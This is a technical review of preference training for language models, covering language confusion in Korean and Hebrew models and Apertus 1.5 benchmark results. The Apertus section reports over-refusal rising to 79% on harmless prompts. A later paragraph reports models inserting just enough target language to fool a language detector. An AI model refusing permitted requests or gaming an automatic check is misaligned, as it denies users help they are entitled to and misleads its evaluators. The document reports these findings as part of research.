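SFT data that was only 10% non-English almost eliminated lines in the wrong language. But preference training made stray words in the wrong language more common, even when half of its data was multilingual. The researchers suggest likelihood displacement as a possible cause but did not test this.

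Newer models have the problem too. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found characters from unrelated scripts, most often Cyrillic, in 1.9% of one OLMo model's answers to Korean questions after SFT and in 7.8% after DPO. None of this preference training was aimed at language choice.

### What a wrong-language negative adds

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that imitation can't fully eliminate language confusion because it never penalises the wrong language. They tracked the loss of two model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, on Korean text and on text that mixed Korean with other languages. Both losses fell steadily during initial training, as expected, since a model that learns two languages should also get better at predicting mixtures of them. The gap between the losses did not widen in OLMo2, which is stronger evidence for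 their suspicion.

One of their preference pairs begins as follows.

| Part of the pair | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 여행 준비를 위한 최고의 팁은 무엇입니까? | What are the best tips for preparing for a trip? |
| Chosen | 간식과 물과 같은 물품이 충분한지 확인하십시오. | Check that you have enough snacks, water and so on. |
| Rejected | Make sure you have enough supplies, such as snacks and water. | The same tip, in English |

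Both answers continue with the same advice about planning the route and packing. Suppose the log-probabilities of the full answers change as follows, with β = 0.1.

| | Korean answer | English answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −45 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After SFT on the Korean answer | −52 | −45 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| After DPO | −52 | −57 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

In this example, SFT makes the Korean answer more likely, but the English one remains about 1,100 times as likely. DPO also makes the English answer less likely, which leaves the Korean one about 150 times as likely as the English one. Since both answers give the same advice, the loss rewards little besides the change of language.

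SFT can still do more than this example suggests. The first token largely determines the language of an answer, and the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1. If SFT raises the chance of a Korean opening to 90%, at most 10% remains for an English one.

Besides penalising the choice of language, DPO lowers the probability of every later word in the English answer, although "snacks and water" would be good advice if the user had asked in English. A model trained only on pairs like this one might also learn to answer everything in Korean. Adding pairs with an English prompt, an English chosen answer and a Korean rejected one should counteract both effects.

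### SFT, DPO and ORPO compared

Lee and colleagues mainly tested Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the chosen answer and adds a penalty when the rejected answer's odds are too high relative to the chosen one's. It does both in one stage and needs no reference model.

They trained on about 10,000 pairs and sampled three answers to each of 1,000 Korean prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers in which over 90% of sentences were almost entirely Korean, at two sampling temperatures.

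| Model and temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 0.7 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 1.2 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| OLMo2 7B, 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| OLMo2 7B, 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

ORPO produced the largest gap between the loss on Korean answers and the loss on wrong-language ones, at 0.84 for SmolLM2 and 4.68 for OLMo2. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a gap of 4.68 makes a typical wrong-language token about 108 times less likely than a typical Korean one. But ORPO's answers were hardly better than SFT's. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the wrong language is an effective fix, but their results don't show that the penalty was necessary.

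They do not explain DPO's weaker results. DPO has no imitation term, so it can widen the margin between preferred and rejected answers without making Korean likely enough, and a high temperature then makes the remaining English tokens more likely to appear. The DPO runs also used a different optimiser and a smaller batch.

Imitation looks less attractive in a broader comparison in *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. In the table, a clean answer may contain English words but none from any other unintended language. Accuracy is the average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

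| Method | Clean answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 |

SFT removed about three-quarters of the confused answers but lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. DPO removed about half and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Some of the accuracy loss from SFT may reflect the quality of the example answers, which SFT trains the model to reproduce in full.

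TLPO, the researchers' method, avoids most of the loss by training only at the point where the language changes. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there, checks which would lead to the wrong language, and shifts probability from those to the others. Its results support the objection that penalising the whole rejected answer also suppresses useful content.

When any English word counted as an error, DPO raised the share of clean answers from 63.3% to 72.7%, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. SFT lowered the share to 47.2%. But SFT's accuracy scores are identical under both rules, so both results probably come from the same SFT model, trained on answers that contained English terms.

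### How two Hebrew projects made their pairs

DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew model based on Mistral 7B, sometimes changed language in the middle of a conversation. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2024) describes adding pairs whose chosen and rejected answers were identical except for language. The conversations came from the SFT data in both English and Hebrew, so the model had to follow the user's language and could not simply favour Hebrew. These pairs made up about 10% of the DPO data.

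The next generation of the model changed language in a different situation. *Dicta-LM 3.0* reports that after a large tool result, such as a web page in English, the model would continue in the language of that result even if the user had written in Hebrew. To make pairs for this, the team:

1. added an instruction after the tool result to give the final answer in Hebrew, or in English where that was the right language;
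2. sampled an answer from the model;
3. deleted the instruction before storing the pair.

With the instruction removed from the pair, the model has to learn to return to the user's language unprompted, rather than to follow an explicit request.

These pairs and others about the model's name and identity made up a few thousand of the 260,000 used for DPO. The versions of the model that reason before answering trained only on these two kinds of pairs, for 30 updates of 144 pairs each, or 4,320 pairs at most. Neither Hebrew project reports how often its model changed language before and after training, so they show how to set up this training but provide little evidence that the pairs worked.

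### Prompts that mix two languages

Oh and colleagues measured the effect of such pairs using prompts that mix Korean and English. Bilingual users often write this way but seldom say which language they want the answer in. They did so in only 45 of the 335 mixed-language conversations the researchers examined.

Native speakers judged which language they would expect a reply in. They expected an English answer to an English question containing a few Korean nouns. If a user asked in Korean for help with an English text, they expected a summary to be in Korean but an edited version to stay in English. GPT-5.1 replied in the expected language for only 24.4% of English questions with Korean nouns. All five models tested almost always used the right language when told which one to use, so they were able to write the answers but often chose the wrong language without that instruction.

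The researchers made 1,079 pairs from questions that mixed English and Korean. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had already been through SFT and general DPO, wrote the answers. The chosen answer was in the language that supplied the question's grammar, and the rejected one was not. If the model didn't produce an answer in the right language by itself, the researchers got one by telling it explicitly which language to use. With a batch size of 64, one pass through the pairs took at most 17 updates.

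The team left out the reference model to save memory, so the margin was β times the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the travel example, this changes the margin before training from 0 to −1.5 and the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.82. This version concentrates training on prompts where the model still favours the wrong language.

The table gives the percentage of answers in the expected language. Only the first two kinds of prompt appeared in training.

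| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English question with Korean nouns | 57.36 | 66.28 |
| Korean question with English nouns | 99.29 | 99.65 |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.84 | 83.96 |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.90 | 43.77 |
| English question with Chinese nouns | 32.47 | 49.07 |
| Chinese question with English nouns | 97.42 | 95.94 |

The improvement on English questions with Chinese nouns shows that the model learned something more general than how to handle Korean. It may have become more likely to answer in English, which would also explain the small loss on Chinese questions, though Korean questions showed no similar loss. The model still answered in the wrong language on half of the English questions with Chinese nouns.

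The model got worse at English instructions about Korean texts. The training pairs contained no requests to edit or summarise a separate text, where the right language for the answer depends on the task. The researchers built the test prompts with English instructions from only 54 templates, and those with Korean instructions from 57, so a few templates could account for much of the change in either set.

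Adding a rule to the system prompt requires no training, but it didn't work for every model. For English questions with Korean nouns, the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.7% to 96.5% but lowered OLMo's from 57.4% to 34.1%.

### Why so few pairs can help

Most preference labels require a judgement about quality, and judges make mistakes. But a program can usually identify the language of an answer, and the team knows in advance which language it wants. When the chosen and rejected answers also share their content, the model has few irrelevant differences to learn.

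The model also needs only a small adjustment to choose the right language. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B was liable to switch languages. A token in the wrong language was the most likely choice at 56.7% of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.3%. Their method blocks tokens from unwanted scripts as the model writes, without retraining it. It can't stop the model from answering a French question in English, because it puts both languages in the same group.

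Reinforcement learning can also reward the right language, but Dobler and colleagues point out that the model must already use that language at least sometimes. A temporary instruction avoids this problem when making DPO pairs. Models can also game an automatic reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models that reasoned largely in English or Chinese and added just enough of the target language to pass the language detector. Offline DPO avoids this because it doesn't use a detector during training.

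It is less clear whether small datasets work because of the rejected answers. Oh and colleagues did not run SFT on their 1,079 chosen answers for comparison. In the Command R experiment, a small share of multilingual SFT data was enough to correct most lines.

### Correct language, awkward Korean

An answer can be in the right language and still read badly. Oh and colleagues found that models often wrote Korean as if translating English word for word. In advice about a social media campaign, one model translated "challenge" as 도전 과제, roughly "a difficult task", where Koreans would use the loanword 챌린지. Such answers count as correct, as do those with a few stray foreign words, because the test measures only which language most sentences are in. The researchers don't report whether their pairs reduced the stray characters that had become more common after general DPO.

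Pairs that differ only in language can't teach a model cultural fit. If a Hebrew answer about taxes and its English counterpart both describe American rules, DPO will train the model to prefer the Hebrew answer without correcting the advice. To improve the advice or the style, a team needs pairs in which both answers are in Hebrew and a Hebrew speaker has chosen the better one.

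## Which abilities improve and which do not

Developers often judge DPO by chat win rates. A higher win rate may not mean a better model, because chat tests barely measure abilities such as factual knowledge, calculation and understanding of other languages. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 on all of these before and after DPO and found very uneven gains.

### Chat and 32 other tests

The table shows nine of the 33 development tests on which the team compared versions of an intermediate 8-billion-parameter model. All scores are percentages.

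| Test | What it measures | After SFT | After offline DPO | After online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | English chat, length-controlled win rate | 20.4 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| GSM8K | School maths in English | 73.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| MGSM | School maths in 11 languages | 79.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 63.8 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Global-MMLU | Exam questions in 15 languages | 57.9 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
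| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages | 46.2 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| CulturalBench | Knowledge of cultures around the world, in English | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, in English | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Short answers from a passage, in English | 16.5 | 13.6 | 27.2 |

Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 29.5 points and the other 32 scores by an average of 1.8. The nine tests of English knowledge and reasoning improved by 3.0 points on average, and the nine multilingual and cultural tests by 0.6. Offline DPO had the highest AlpacaEval score of the four ways of running DPO that the team compared, but the lowest overall average.

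The fall in the MGSM score is weak evidence that the model got worse at maths. The drop is 44 of 2,750 problems, and the score depends heavily on how a model writes its answers. In a separate SFT experiment, Apertus models that mostly gave just the final number scored between 27.2 and 39.2, while models that wrote out their working scored 69.9.

### Gains and recoveries at 70 billion parameters

The larger model was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. The next table compares one offline DPO run with one online DPO run, both starting from that reinforcement-trained model, using averages for groups of tests.

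| Ability | Before DPO | After offline DPO | After online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Cultural knowledge | 63.6 | 71.1 | 67.1 |
| Multilingual tests | 57.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Maths | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Mean answer length in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |

Offline DPO doubled both the chat score and answer length, but maths, knowledge and instruction following got worse. Cultural knowledge rose by 7.5 points, which seems to contradict the flat result for the smaller model.

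Most of that increase was probably a recovery. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on CulturalBench after SFT, 55.3% after reinforcement learning and 77.1% after the full preference stage (offline, then online DPO). Scores on the other two cultural tests rose by only about two points each during the preference stage. Reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks probably disrupted how the model responded to this kind of question. The model is unlikely to have forgotten a fifth of the answers and then relearned them from general chat data.

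The full preference stage raised the average over 37 tests by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. Maths improved by 4.1 and 4.8 points, reversing the loss from offline DPO alone. A few tests account for much of these gains.

For the smaller model, CommonsenseQA rose from 27.6% to 75.5%, which accounts for 1.3 points of the 5.5-point average gain. At least part of this rise was another recovery, because the model had scored 50.8% after SFT. For the larger model, nearly half the average gain came from four tests that use an LLM judge: AlpacaEval, two versions of Arena-Hard, and a test of agreement with the Apertus charter.

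The averages also leave out a serious side effect. During the preference stage, the smaller model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 7.6% to 79.0%, and the larger model's rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the exact level means little, but a user would notice a rise this large. About 11% of the preference prompts came from safety datasets, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether those prompts caused the change.

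Preference training can also damage abilities that are absent from its data. None of the pairs contained images. Most image skills improved anyway, but scores for drawing a box around an object described in words fell by about 17 points. The models still found the object but drew the box too loosely.

### Longer answers

One explanation for the uneven results is that DPO makes answers longer and judges like long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Pythia-2.8B, using the dialogue and Reddit summarisation data from the original DPO experiments. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

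A difference of four tokens can hardly explain such growth by itself. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. DPO had extended a slight preference for length far beyond the range the data supported, much as it did with section headings in the delta learning experiment.

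Their remedy adds a length term to the loss:

−log σ(margin + α × [length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer])

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At a margin of 0, the expression inside σ is 1, so the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter therefore have more influence on training.

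This term made answers much shorter without significantly changing GPT-4's win rates at the same β. Penalised runs with a small β produced answers as short as an ordinary run with β = 0.5, with win rates close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarisation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise reports better performance, especially in reasoning, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

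The Apertus results also show that chat scores can rise without longer answers. During the smaller model's preference stage, its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.6% to 32.7% while its average answer shrank from 359 to 338 tokens. Online DPO on the larger model also improved chat while shortening answers. AlpacaEval already corrects for length, but a statistical correction may not remove the effects of everything that changes with length.

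Length could still explain much of the larger model's chat gain after offline DPO, because its answers doubled in length even with the length-normalised loss that Xu and colleagues used. But the answers had been too short after reinforcement learning, so some of the added text may have been useful. The team could settle this by repeating the run on pairs of equal length, or with a length penalty, and asking people to compare the results, but they report no such run.

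Longer answers can also lower a score. SQuADv2 measures word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference has two words and the model answers correctly with a 20-word sentence containing both, its precision is 2/20 and its recall is 2/2, which combine to a score of only 0.18. This may be why the larger model's SQuADv2 score fell from 31.9% to 19.1% during the preference stage.

Length has no such effect on XNLI, CulturalBench or CommonsenseQA, where the model writes nothing and a program compares the probabilities of fixed options. Length could therefore explain why a model improves in chat but stays level on these tests. It can't explain gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions scored the same way, where the smaller model rose from 49.5% to 55.0% after offline DPO.

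### Mostly English prompts

The preference prompts are mainly in English. Only 2.4% came from the multilingual Aya collection, though other sources may include some prompts in other languages. If this mix limited the gains in other languages, scores should improve more on English tests than on their multilingual counterparts. The table shows the change in points for the same intermediate 8-billion-parameter model as before. ARC contains school science questions.

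| English test | Offline | Online | Multilingual counterpart | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +5.5 | +9.6 | TruthfulQA in 31 languages | +2.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU | +4.5 | +4.5 | Global-MMLU | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | +4.2 | +6.9 | ARC in 31 languages | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| GSM8K | +7.8 | +7.5 | MGSM | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| IFEval | +2.6 | +5.7 | Multi-IF | +4.8 | +7.9 |

English gained more in four of the five comparisons, but most of these tests differ in more than language. On MMLU, for example, the model writes out its reasoning, whereas on Global-MMLU it only gives an answer. The two TruthfulQA tests are the fairest comparison because they use the same scoring, and the multilingual gain there was about half the English one. The final models also gained more in English, with the smaller model improving by 7.2 points in English and 3.7 across languages, and the larger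 by 8.9 and 6.3. Errors in translated test questions may explain part of the difference.

The shortage of multilingual prompts therefore probably matters, but it can't explain the flat results on CulturalBench and CommonsenseQA, which are in English. BLEnD, another cultural test in English, rose only from 65.6% to 65.9%.

A direct test would be to translate most of the preference prompts into other languages, generate new answers in those languages, and keep the number of pairs and all other settings the same. The closest existing evidence is from CroCo, where target-language pairs brought no larger average gain than English pairs on tests of knowledge and language understanding when Italian was left out. Dang and colleagues got higher win rates by spreading a fixed number of pairs over more languages, but they measured chat. Multilingual pairs may therefore improve a model's answers in other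 languages without improving its knowledge.

### Whether DPO adds knowledge

The third explanation is that preference pairs mainly train a model to make better use of knowledge it already has. Online DPO works largely this way because its pairs contain only the model's own answers. It can make the model produce a fact more often if the model already produces it occasionally, but a fact the model never produces can't appear in a chosen answer.

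Offline DPO has no such limit. Its chosen answers for Apertus often came from models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which can presumably answer factual questions that an 8-billion-parameter model can't. Offline and online DPO both raised MMLU to 68.3%, and they reached 36.7% and 36.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. If the larger models' answers had added much knowledge, offline DPO should have done better than online DPO on these exam questions. The two methods also used different losses and learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers, but it gives no sign that Apertus gained knowledge from the larger models.

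Other Apertus results also suggest that the preference stage improved the use of existing abilities. It ran with thinking mode disabled but raised the average in thinking mode by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. On HELMET, a set of tasks with long inputs, the larger model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 34.7% to 42.1%, although the team limited offline pairs to 4,096 tokens and online prompts and answers to 2,048 each. Such short pairs can't have taught the model to find information in a document of that length, so they must have improved how it used an ability from earlier training.

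PreciseWiki measures knowledge more directly, using short factual questions. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model answered 15.2% of them correctly, compared with 18.8% for Apertus 1.0. However, it declined to answer 87.1% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 27.0%. These figures cover the whole of training, and without scores from just before and after DPO, we can't tell how much of either change came from DPO.

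The DPO loss does not prevent a model from learning something new. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy, and SFT alone reached 89.87%. Running DPO after SFT gave 90.05%, a gain too small to mean much with one run per method.

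With only two possible labels, however, the methods are almost the same. If the model gives the correct label a score s_c and the wrong one s_r, the SFT loss is

−log σ(s_c − s_r)

and Feng and Yang's DPO loss, which leaves out the reference model, is

−log σ(β × [s_c − s_r])

The pairs contain exactly the information in the correct labels, so DPO can learn the task from them. In a chat answer, however, a new fact may take up only a few of the hundreds of tokens, and most of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers may be unrelated to that fact.

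A better test would start with facts that are missing from, say, 1,000 of a model's sampled answers. Researchers could put each fact in the chosen answer and a plausible error in the rejected one, run DPO, and then ask for the fact in different words and in other languages. Running SFT on the same chosen answers would show whether comparing them with rejected ones adds anything beyond imitation. No such experiment appears to have been published for chat models. The view that DPO mostly brings out knowledge a model already has therefore fits the Apertus results but hasn't been tested directly.
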